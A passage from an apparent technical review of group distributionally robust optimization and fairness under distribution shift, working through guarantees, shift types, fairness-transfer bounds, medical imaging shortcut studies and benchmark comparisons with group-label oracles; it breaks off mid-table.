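which is 15/25, or 60%, in the example. They also tested the idea on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. One classifier had to have nearly equal error rates across four groups defined by race and sex, and the other had only a loose version of this constraint. On test data with the original mix, the constrained classifier was slightly less accurate (66.0% against 66.8%). When the researchers resampled the test data so that the four groups were equally large,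 it was more accurate (65.2% against 63.4%).

Guarding against every possible mix can mean a higher average error at some mixes. Suppose the example included a third model, with errors of 8% in group 1 and 18% in group 2. Group DRO would still select the oracle, because its worst-group error is 15% rather than 18%, but the third model has the lowest average error of the three whenever group 2 makes up between 20% and 70% of patients. Konti and colleagues would choose the third model if the lowest attainable errors were 4% in group 1 and 14% in group 2, because they minimise the largest excess over the attainable loss in any group. That excess is 4 points for the third model, 11 for the oracle and 16 for ERM. The attainable loss is unknown in practice, so they estimate it for each group by cross-validation.

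The mixture guarantee applies to averages of a loss. AUROC is not such an average, because it compares sick patients with healthy ones, who may come from different groups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove that one model can have a higher AUROC than another in every group but a lower one overall (*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*). Suppose there are two equally large groups, and half the patients in each are sick. Model A ranks patients perfectly within each group but scores everyone in group 2 above everyone in group 1. Half of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient span the two groups, and A ranks half of those wrongly. Its AUROC is therefore 1 in each group but 0.75 overall, lower than that of a model with 0.80 both within and between groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues also audited 595 pairs of uncertainty scores for a language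 model's answers and found 66 in which one score did better on all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them.

### When patients within a group change

A new scanner, a different rate of disease or a different way of coding diagnoses can change the risk within a group, and the mixture guarantee does not cover this. A weaker guarantee remains if the change is small. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between any group's distribution at the old hospital and at the new one. This distance is the greatest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to the same event. No group's risk can change by more than $d$. Writing $R'_g$ for risks at the new hospital, $h^\ast$ for the oracle and $h$ for any rival,

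$$\max_g R'_g(h^\ast)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(h^\ast)+d\ \le\ \max_g R_g(h)+d\ \le\ \max_g R'_g(h)+2d$$

The oracle's worst-group risk can exceed the rival's by at most $2d$. This bound is useful if $d$ is 0.01. But if software can almost always identify which of two scanners produced an image, $d$ is close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how the oracle can fail. A developer at hospital A has unlimited data and can choose between two rules for reading a scan. One rule uses the shape of a lesion, and the other uses a highlight that the scanner's software adds to suspicious areas. Men make up 80% of the patients.

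| Rule | Error for men, hospital A | Error for women, hospital A | Average, hospital A | Error for men, hospital B | Error for women, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion shape | 10% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Software highlight | 15% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

At hospital A, ERM selects lesion shape, which has the lower average error, while group DRO with true sex labels selects the highlight, which has the lower worst-group error. Hospital B has the same mix of men and women, but its scanner places highlights at random. There, the group DRO model's worst-group error rises to 50%, while ERM's is still 20%.

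With other figures, ERM could have been the model that relied on the highlight. Group DRO is often used to discourage such shortcuts, but it can do so only if a shortcut works less well in one of the labelled groups. The highlight worked equally well for men and women at hospital A, so the developer could not have detected the problem from the sex labels.

Group labels can still be useful without a guarantee. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict income from census data, with six groups defined by race and income. They gave every level of education equal weight in training but kept the natural distribution of education in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for an extension of Group DRO that also allows for change within groups.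 The extension alters each training example slightly to raise its loss, then runs Group DRO on the raised losses.

The difference between 56% and 61% is about as large as the variation between training runs. The extension's advantage was larger when Konti and colleagues varied the share of people with more education from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then about 40–45%, and the extension's was 60–63% at its best setting. Both methods use true group labels, so a study that takes ordinary Group DRO as its upper bound may be setting that bound too low for this kind of shift.

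*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also extends Group DRO to changes within groups. It points out that some common alternatives can only reweight the training examples. For example, giving more weight to images from one scanner doesn't supply images from another.

### Which shifts source labels can help with

Let $x$ be the model's inputs, $y$ the outcome and $a$ the patient's attribute, such as sex. The population's distribution factorises in two ways:

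$$P(x,y,a)=P(a)\,P(y\mid a)\,P(x\mid y,a)=P(a)\,P(x\mid a)\,P(y\mid x,a)$$

Researchers classify shifts by which factors change.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example | Do group labels from the source help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mix | $P(a)$ | $P(x,y\mid a)$ | More patients are women | Yes, through the mixture guarantee |
| Covariate shift | $P(x\mid a)$ | $P(y\mid x,a)$ | More patients arrive with mild symptoms | Sometimes |
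| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x,a\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common | Yes, if the groups separate sick from healthy patients |
| Group-conditional prevalence shift | $P(y\mid a)$ | $P(x\mid y,a)$ | A disease becomes more common in women only | Yes, if the groups combine attribute and disease |
| Change in the outcome given the features | $P(y\mid x,a)$ | Possibly $P(x\mid a)$ | A hospital starts coding borderline cases as disease | Not by themselves |

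Under covariate shift, the best prediction for a given patient stays the same. If the model set is flexible, the data are plentiful and the training set includes patients like those at the new hospital, ERM can learn these predictions without group labels. Labels matter more when a group is rare or when a simple model can improve accuracy for some patients only by reducing it for others.

When prevalence changes, whether the guarantee holds depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose that, for both women and men, model U misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, while model V misses 10% and wrongly flags 12%. If 10% of patients are sick, U has an error rate of 7.5% and V has 11.8%, so an oracle trained with sex labels selects U. If half the patients are sick, U's error rate is 17.5% and V's is 11%. V has the lower error rate once prevalence exceeds about 26%.

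An oracle trained on sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men selects V, which has a worst-group error of 12%, compared with 30% for U. V's overall error can't exceed 12% at any prevalence, because changes in prevalence only alter the mix of these four groups. However, V has a higher error rate than U at the original hospital.

When a hospital changes its coding, the correct answer changes for some patients. The developer can't learn the new answer from source labels, and needs either outcomes from the new hospital or knowledge of its coding rules. A new scanner often causes the same problem, because a bright patch that indicated disease on the old scanner may be an artefact on the new one.

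Group labels from the source population are more useful when developers know what will change. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) simulates a flu test that uses a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature, at sites that measure temperature differently. A model with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites diverged. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but widened the gap in error rates between age groups. Also training the model to equalise error rates, using age labels from the source, kept accuracy stable and the gap small. The researchers knew in advance that temperature would be the unreliable input. The paper also shows that the general problem has no solution without further assumptions, and its method excludes shifts that affect the outcome directly.

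### How much fairness carries over

A developer may not know how the new hospital differs, but she may be able to put an upper limit on the difference. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds on fairness gaps for this situation, using two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates in each group.

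For covariate shift with two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, their bound on the demographic parity gap Δ is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \Delta_{\text{old}}+\sum_g\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

Here $\beta_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the model flags at the old hospital. The ratio $\omega_g(x)$ is how common patients with inputs $x$ are in that group at the new hospital, divided by how common they are at the old one. Its variance is over patients at the old hospital. The change in a group's flagged share equals the covariance between $\omega_g$ and the model's decision, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Adding the largest possible change in each group gives the bound.

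Suppose the model flags 20% of each group, and in each group half the patients become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common. The variance of $\omega_g$ is 0.04, so the bound on the gap's growth is 16 points. This shift could actually add at most 8 points, if all flagged patients in one group became more common and all flagged patients in the other became less common. The bound also requires the old hospital's data to include every kind of patient found at the new one, a condition that images from an entirely new scanner violate.

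Chen and colleagues define label shift separately for each group, so it is the same as group-conditional prevalence shift. Let $T_g$ be the true-positive rate in group $g$ and $F_g$ the false-positive rate. If prevalence in each group changes by at most $B_g$, then for two groups

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \Delta_{\text{old}}+\sum_g B_g\,|T_g-F_g|$$

Equalised odds does not change. Sick women at the new hospital resemble sick women at the old one, so a fixed model flags the same share of them as sick. The same is true of the other three combinations of sex and disease.

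Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give exact formulas for this case. With prevalence $\pi_g$, the share of a group that the model flags is

$$\pi_g T_g+(1-\pi_g)F_g$$

and the share of flagged patients who are really sick, the positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{\pi_g T_g}{\pi_g T_g+(1-\pi_g)F_g}$$

Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both sexes, and 20% of each sex have the disease. The model flags 24% of each sex, and two thirds of those flagged are sick. If prevalence rises to 40% among women only, the model flags 38% of women, and 84% of those flagged are sick. The demographic parity gap grows from 0 to 14 points and the gap in positive predictive value from 0 to about 18, while the equalised-odds gap stays at zero. The bound from Chen and colleagues is also 14 points here, so it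 can be tight. If prevalence also rose to 40% among men, the demographic parity gap would be zero but the bound would be 28 points, because it doesn't account for the direction of each change.

These results apply to any fixed model, including the oracle and the models compared with it. Under group-conditional prevalence shift, each model keeps its equalised-odds gap, so the differences between models on that measure stay the same. Their ranking on demographic parity may change. For example, if the oracle's demographic parity gap is 2 points, another model's is 5, and either gap could grow by 8, the other model may have the smaller gap at the new hospital.

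Asiaee and Aryan show that a developer can also use source group labels to calculate a model's error at a new site without knowing any outcomes there. The developer measures each group's true- and false-positive rates at the source, then estimates each group's prevalence at the new site from the new patients' inputs and recorded groups. The method fails if the new site doesn't record groups or if sick patients there look different from sick patients at the source.

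They used this approach to adjust decision thresholds for demographic parity on simulated data. The adjustment reduced the parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. A reference they call the oracle, which tuned its thresholds with true outcomes from the target, had a larger parity gap (3.7 points) but higher accuracy (81.8%) and a smaller equalised-odds gap (10.4 points against about 15). Its thresholds therefore gave a different balance between the measures. The difference in parity gap was also small compared with the variation between runs.

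Real shifts rarely fit one type exactly. Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on classifiers that predicted income from US census data. For changes within a state between 2014 and 2018, which were close to label shift, the bound overestimated the growth in the demographic parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. For differences between states, which were closer to covariate shift, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some decision thresholds.

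### A test on medical data

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, examined which kinds of shift occur between medical datasets. They drew a causal graph of each task. In the graph for skin disease, for example, age and sex affect both the condition and the photograph, and the condition affects the photograph. For each variable, they tested whether its distribution still differed between the two sites after reweighting patients to balance the variable's causes. They represented each photograph by a model's predictions, because comparing raw pixels would be impractical. When they compared random halves of the same dataset, they found a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended.

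The dermatology model learned from 12,024 American cases to choose among 26 common skin conditions and an "other" category. On American test cases, the largest gap between age groups in top-3 accuracy (how often the correct condition is among the model's three best guesses) was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points. The group mix differed between the two countries, with a median age of 44 in Colombia and 40 in the American data. The prevalence of three conditions also differed after adjustment for age and sex, and the photographs differed even after adjustment for age, sex and condition.

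The other application used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The researchers trained the model on general units and tested it on cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1 to 2.7 points. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from among the worse served to among the better served. Demographics, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the units. The tests found no significant further difference in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, but they can miss differences when samples are small.

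Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the intensive-care predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, using data from the general units. In those units, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose to 11.4 points, and the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The experiment shows that a correction based on true group labels can improve fairness in the source population and worsen it elsewhere. It doesn't show how a Group DRO oracle would have performed, because Schrouff and colleagues did not train one. The approach of Singh and colleagues would not have solved the problem, because under the causal graph for this task it would have left no usable inputs.

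Schrouff and colleagues advised developers to collect a small sample from the intended site early, to test for shifts before choosing a remedy. Theory has since advanced mainly for narrower problems. Chen and colleagues, also in 2022, noted that their bounds for covariate and label shift can't simply be added together when both occur. The 2025 extension of Group DRO covers several changes at once, but only if each group stays within a chosen distance of its training data. Asiaee and Aryan obtained exact results in 2026 by assuming that patients with the same group and disease status look the same at both sites, which appears to be untrue of the Colombian photographs.

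## Experiments that vary which groups the model is given

Work on chest X-rays suggests that true sex labels can be the wrong labels to train on, even when the test measures fairness between women and men and a model trained with those labels is the obvious oracle.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models on CheXpert and on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men in the NIH images whatever the share of women in the training data, and better on women in CheXpert. If a shortage of women caused the gap between the sexes, the models should have done better on whichever sex dominated the training data. Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue obscures the lungs, but the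 gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped away the lower two fifths of every image.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) identified a likely cause of the reversal that Weng and colleagues saw: chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The model gave higher disease scores to images with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, the figures were 23.0% and 14.7%. A model that treats drains as a sign of disease would therefore detect more of the sick men in the NIH collection and raise more false alarms for men in CheXpert, which fits the reversal.

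On CheXpert test data with the natural distribution of drains, AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues gave both sexes the same rate of drains in the test data, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). A small real difference may remain, but drains seem to explain most of the gap. The evidence on ECG wires is weaker because Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the test with balanced data. They found that wires were common in the images that a model wrongly flagged as showing atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and suggested that wires might explain the sex gap for that disease.

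Balancing the training data by sex does not remove this shortcut, because a drain still predicts disease in both women and men.

### A test with a planted shortcut

Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same structure as the X-ray case. Each has an outcome Y, an attribute A that serves as a shortcut to Y, and a group S on which they assess fairness.

| Dataset | Outcome Y | Shortcut A | Assessed group S | Examples |
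|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

The training examples were selected so that Y, A and S each split evenly. The shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of examples with S=0 and 80% of those with S=1, or 87.5% overall. In the test set, all eight combinations of Y, A and S are equally common, so the shortcut is right half the time, which is no better than chance. On CheXpert, ordinary training reached 89.8% accuracy on validation images, which had the same shortcut as the training images, but only 65.9% on the test set.

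Alloula and colleagues tested four methods. Group DRO and resampling both change how much weight each group gets. Domain-independent learning gives each group its own final classifier on top of a shared network, and at test time uses whichever classifier responds most strongly. CFair trains the network to produce internal features that are similar across groups. They ran the two reweighting methods with 15 ways of dividing the data into groups and the other two with 12, for a total of 306 models.

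The next table gives accuracy in the worse-off S group and the accuracy gap between the two S groups, averaged over the four datasets and two reweighting methods.

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy across S | Accuracy gap across S |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| S combined with Y | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| A | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| A combined with Y | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
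| Y, S and A combined | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Training on S, the groups used in the test, did no better than training on random groups. It was 1.1 points worse than ERM, but the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points, so the true labels appear not to have helped here and may have done slight harm. Training on A combined with Y was 8.5 points better than training on S.

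The harm is clearer in overall AUROC. Training on S reduced AUROC in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, by as much as 0.14 for CFair on the digits. The paper reports no effect of S in the "remaining 4", which leaves two combinations unaccounted for.

The results behind these averages also differ widely between datasets. Under ERM, the gap across S on the test set was 19.4 points for the digits, 5.2 for CheXpert, 0.9 for CelebA and 0.6 for Civil Comments, and the fall in the average gap comes from the digits. On CheXpert, the medical dataset, training with groups defined by pacemaker and disease raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 63.3% to 69.8% with one reweighting method and 65.5% with the other, but did not narrow the gap between the sexes. This supports the claim about worst-group accuracy but not the claim about the gap. The row labels for the separate datasets in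 the paper's appendix don't match its main table, so these figures assume the order that reproduces the published averages.

Small gaps are expected on this test set. In the training population, a model that used only the shortcut would be right for 95% of one S group and 80% of the other, a gap of 15 points. On the test set, it would be right for half of each group and have no gap. The CheXpert results partly fit this pattern, with a sex gap of 11.6 points on the validation images and 5.2 on the test images. The large gap for the digits suggests that the network relied on the background more for one digit colour than for the other.

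### Why the true S labels did not help

Reweighting can change how common a group is, but not the mix of examples inside it, so the effect of any grouping on the training data can be calculated by hand. The eight combinations of Y, S and A fall into four types, each occurring once for Y=0 and once for Y=1. The table gives the share of one combination of each type, so each column adds up to 50%.

| Type of example | Training data | Balanced by S | Balanced by A combined with Y | Test data |
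|---|---|---|---|---|
| S=0, shortcut right | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| S=0, shortcut wrong | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| S=1, shortcut right | 20.00% | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| S=1, shortcut wrong | 5.00% | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |

Balancing by sex (S) changes nothing, because S=0 and S=1 already make up half the data each. The same is true of balancing by effusion (Y), by pacemaker (A), or by S combined with Y. Combining A with Y gives four groups of unequal size. Patients with both a pacemaker and an effusion make up 43.75% of the training data, and patients with a pacemaker but no effusion make up 6.25%. Balancing brings each group to 25%, which quadruples the weight of the examples where the shortcut fails.

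Alloula and colleagues measure how far each reweighted training set is from the test set with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With $p_j$ for the share of combination $j$ in the training data,

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

For the original data, and equally for the data balanced by S, this gives

$$D=\tfrac14\left(\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2375}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.0125}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.05}\right)=\tfrac14(-0.642+2.303-0.470+0.916)=0.527$$

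After balancing by A combined with Y, it is

$$D=\tfrac14(-0.082+0.916+0.090-0.470)=0.113$$

Balancing by all three variables makes the training data match the test data exactly, so the divergence is zero. These results agree with the published figures, which are the divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution, in natural-log units. The paper writes the divergence in the opposite order, with the training distribution first. That order gives 0.344 for the original data and 0.098 after balancing by A combined with Y, but the argument works with either order.

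A model's error can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. For the original data, that distance is 37.5 points, which equals the drop in accuracy for a model that uses only the shortcut (87.5% in training, 50% in the test). After balancing by A combined with Y, the distance is 17 points.

Group DRO does not balance groups exactly, and with S labels it could give more weight to S=1, where the shortcut fails more often. But even if it gave S=0 no weight, the shortcut would still be right for 80% of the remaining examples.

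Balancing by A combined with Y leaves some of the shortcut in place. In the reweighted data, the shortcut gives the correct outcome for 73% of examples with S=0 and 36% of those with S=1. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining divergence to a new correlation between S and Y, but the reweighted data show no such correlation, since S=1 makes up 63% of the examples for both outcomes. Instead, A and Y are now correlated in opposite directions within the two S groups. Adding S to the grouping removes these correlations, which may be why that grouping had the highest accuracy. True S labels can therefore be useful once the developer also has labels for the shortcut.

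Across the four datasets, the correlation between low divergence and high AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.97 for the reweighting methods. But apart from the zero for the full grouping and a few slightly higher values for noisy labels, the divergences are all either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mostly shows that groupings that weaken the shortcut do better than groupings that don't.

### Noisy, finer and random groups

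Alloula and colleagues also gave 1% to 50% of the training examples wrong group labels. When they used the labels for A combined with Y, performance fell once more than 10% were wrong, but Group DRO and resampling still did better than ERM. When half the labels were wrong, worst-group accuracy across S was 74.1%, compared with 77.9% for clean labels and 70.5% for ERM.

The same arithmetic explains this. If a developer replaces half the labels with random ones, drawn in proportion to group size, resampling produces a dataset halfway between the original and the properly balanced one. The shortcut fails in 31% of examples in this dataset, compared with 12.5% in the original and 50% with perfect labels. Inaccurate labels for the shortcut therefore helped more than perfect labels for S. However, the noise in this experiment was random, and errors in real demographic records are often not random.

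Finer groups made little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 77.8% when Alloula and colleagues randomly split each of the four groups for A and Y in two, and 70.0% when they split the groups for S and Y. They also tried a more natural split on Civil Comments, replacing "mentions gender" with separate groups for mentions of men and of other genders, and found no significant change. They conclude that dividing groups further is unlikely to do harm. But the random splits produced only eight groups, so they provide little evidence about an oracle with 80 groups, some containing only a few patients.

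Random groups leave the mix of training data unchanged on average, but worst-group accuracy was still 1.2 points lower than under ERM. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods are worse than ERM when the groups contain no useful information. Tuning may be part of the reason, because they chose the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for ERM and reused them for the other methods, and Group DRO is known to need its own settings.

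JTT, which uses group labels only to choose its settings, gave a contrary result. On CheXpert, its AUROC was 0.791 when Alloula and colleagues chose the settings with sex labels, the same as with labels for pacemaker and disease, and higher than the 0.740 for ERM. Labels that don't help with reweighting can apparently still help a developer choose between trained models. Choosing with all three labels combined gave only 0.682. The rarest combinations each make up 1.25% of 3,225 images, or about 40, and only some of those are in the validation set, so their accuracy estimates must have been very rough.

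### An earlier test of imperfect groups

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, had already shown that Group DRO can fail when its training groups mix examples that follow the shortcut with examples that don't. Their example has two training groups of equal size, in which A and Y are each 0 or 1.

| | Group 1, A=0 | Group 1, A=1 | Group 2, A=0 | Group 2, A=1 |
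|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Y=0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Share with Y=1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

To stop a model from predicting Y=1 whenever A=1, training needs to put more weight on examples with A=1 and Y=0. These are all in group 2, but giving that group more weight also gives more weight to its examples with A=0 and Y=0, which strengthen the link between A=0 and Y=0. If half of each group has A=1, A matches Y in 75% of each group, and therefore in 75% of any mixture of the two.

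They then compared models given groups that separate the shortcut properly with models given imperfect groups, on three tasks. The figures are worst-group accuracies, always measured on the proper groups.

| Task | ERM | Group DRO, proper groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% |

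For the first two tasks, Zhou and colleagues designed the imperfect groups to cause conflicts. In CelebA, for example, they put all 1,387 blond men in a group with 48,749 dark-haired women. Alloula and colleagues reasonably call this construction somewhat unrealistic, but their criticism doesn't apply to the tweet task. Its proper groups combined the writer's dialect, as estimated by a classifier, with the type of tweet (hateful, abusive, spam or normal). The imperfect groups used dialect alone, which a developer worried about unfairness between dialects might well choose. With these groups, group DRO did about as well as ERM, while resampling by dialect reached only 26.1%, eight points below ERM.

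Zhou and colleagues' own method weights individual examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. With the imperfect groups, it reached 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on the tweets. A model can therefore do much better than Group DRO with the same training labels. However, they selected models by worst-group accuracy across the proper groups in the validation data, so the method also used proper group labels.

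### How far the results extend

Alloula and colleagues studied one kind of bias, a spurious correlation that disappears in the test data. They found the same pattern when they repeated the MNIST experiment with a weaker correlation, which held for 77.5% of examples instead of 87.5%. Their results do not cover a disease that looks different in women and men, or one that doctors diagnose less reliably in one sex. Sex labels might be much more useful in those cases, because the difference is between the sexes themselves.

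They also knew the cause of the failure because they had introduced it themselves. A hospital usually doesn't know the cause, and would have to find the shortcut before labeling it. In CheXpert, only 4,862 images had pacemaker annotations. Clustering is one way to search for shortcuts. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found larger performance gaps between clusters of chest X-rays than between demographic groups.

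The uniform test set favours groupings that break the link between A and Y. At a hospital where pacemakers and effusions still occurred together, a model that ignored pacemakers would lose a useful clue. ERM's 89.8% accuracy on the validation images shows how well the shortcut can work when the link holds. A developer who expects the link to weaken only a little has less reason to train the model not to use it.

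Group labels can also make little difference in data without a planted shortcut. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on random samples of several datasets, then continued training on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether this further training used only older patients or none. On photographs of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training had included no images from that source.

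They suggest that a group's share of the data matters when the network represents that group differently from the others. Part of this is provable, because if sick women and sick men have nearly the same distribution of internal features, any final classifier that uses those features must detect nearly the same proportion of each, whatever mix of patients it learned from. The models had already seen every group in their initial training, so the experiment doesn't show that a hospital could leave older patients out from the start.

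In the 2025 experiments, the oracle with true labels for S, which was also scored on S, did worse than a model with labels for the cause of the failure combined with the outcome. That model had different information, not less. ERM, which had no group labels, was too close to the S oracle to count as beating it. No model beat the oracle with labels for Y, S and A on average, and the mixture guarantee explains why. The shortcut is right for 95% or 80% of the examples in each S group in the training data but 50% in the test data, so the mix of examples within each S group changes. Within each combination of Y, S and A, only the number of examples changes. An oracle trained on those eight groups therefore keeps its guarantee on the test set, while an oracle trained on S does not.

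## Benchmarks in which methods without group labels approach or beat the oracle

On most standard benchmarks, the oracle trains on the same groups used to evaluate it, and only their proportions differ between training and test. The mixture guarantee therefore applies, so a perfectly trained oracle would have the lowest worst-group risk of any model in its set. Yet since 2022, several methods without full group labels for the training data have matched or beaten oracles in practice. The reason must be limited data, inexact training, the difference between loss and accuracy, or an uneven comparison.

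Most of the evidence comes from five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Bird type combined with background |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities | Hair colour combined with gender |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Answer combined with the presence of a negation |
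| CivilComments | Recognise toxic online comments | Toxicity combined with the identities mentioned |
| COMPAS | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | Outcome combined with race and sex |

### Accuracy rises with the number of labels

The oracle is an upper bound in the experiments that Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. They gave their models group labels for about a tenth of the training examples (a twentieth on CelebA). One baseline runs Group DRO on the labelled examples and discards the rest, while their own method, Worst-off DRO, uses all the examples. The table shows accuracy in the minority group, averaged over three runs.

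| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, labelled examples only | Worst-off DRO | Group DRO, all labels (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60% | 44% | 65% | 83% |
| Coloured digits | 13% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Census income | 68% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
| CelebA | 45% | 40% | 49% | 80% |

As Lokhande and colleagues supplied more group labels, the Group DRO baseline's accuracy rose from 44% to 83% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 80% on CelebA, where it matched the oracle on both. It had to match once it had every label, because the two are then the same method. The more useful finding is that its accuracy was still rising late in the curve, after Worst-off DRO had levelled off.

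Each step along the curve adds training examples as well as group labels, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. On Waterbirds, the Group DRO baseline started with 508 images, only five from the smallest group, while ERM had all 4,795. That probably explains why Group DRO did 16 points worse than ERM despite having true labels.

Worst-off DRO handles a missing label by assuming the worst. It divides each unlabelled example among the groups in whatever way makes the training objective highest, subject to the known labels and the approximate size of each group:

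$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,\frac{\sum_i a_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i a_{ig}}$$

$\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $a_{ig}$ is the share of that example assigned to group $g$, $w_g$ is the weight on the group, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed assignments. Suppose there are three unlabelled examples, and group 1 makes up 60% of the population and has the larger weight relative to its size. Group 1 is assigned 60% of the three examples, or 1.8. It gets all of the example with the highest loss and 0.8 of the example with the next-highest loss, and group 2 gets the rest.

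If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, this objective is never lower than Group DRO's, because the maximum over a set is at least as high as the value at any member. Reducing it therefore also limits the true worst-group loss. But the model also has to guard against many false assignments. The oracle stayed 11 to 31 points ahead, far more than the variation between runs.

### Predicting the missing labels

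Lokhande and colleagues chose not to predict anyone's group, partly to protect people who had withheld that information. Methods that do predict groups have come much closer to the oracle.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict the attribute behind the spurious correlation, such as gender in CelebA. The model learns from a small labelled set, normally the validation set, and from its own confident predictions on unlabelled examples. SSA then runs group DRO on the predicted groups.

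Nam and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA that had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, against 88.5% for an oracle that used more than 180,000 group labels. Their method used labels for only 5% of the validation set, or roughly 1,000 faces, to train a predictor of gender. Blond men are so rare in CelebA that, with one confidence cut-off for all groups, they made up 0.7% of the examples the predictor learned from. A separate cut-off for each group raised their share to about 30%, though the predictor identified gender correctly for only 76% of blond men.

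Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, kept the predictor's probabilities instead of converting them into definite labels. If $p_{ig}$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method, PG-DRO, minimises the highest value of

$$\frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{n_g}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}},\qquad n_g=\sum_i p_{ig}$$

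The second term gives small groups extra weight, and the developer chooses $C$. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO with the same adjustment.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy with all the validation labels, and the standard deviation over three runs. It lists each method next to the oracle from its own paper.

| Benchmark | SSA | Oracle | PG-DRO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
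| Waterbirds | 89.0 ± 0.6% | 89.2 ± 0.2% | 91.0 ± 0.6% | 90.7 ± 0.9% |
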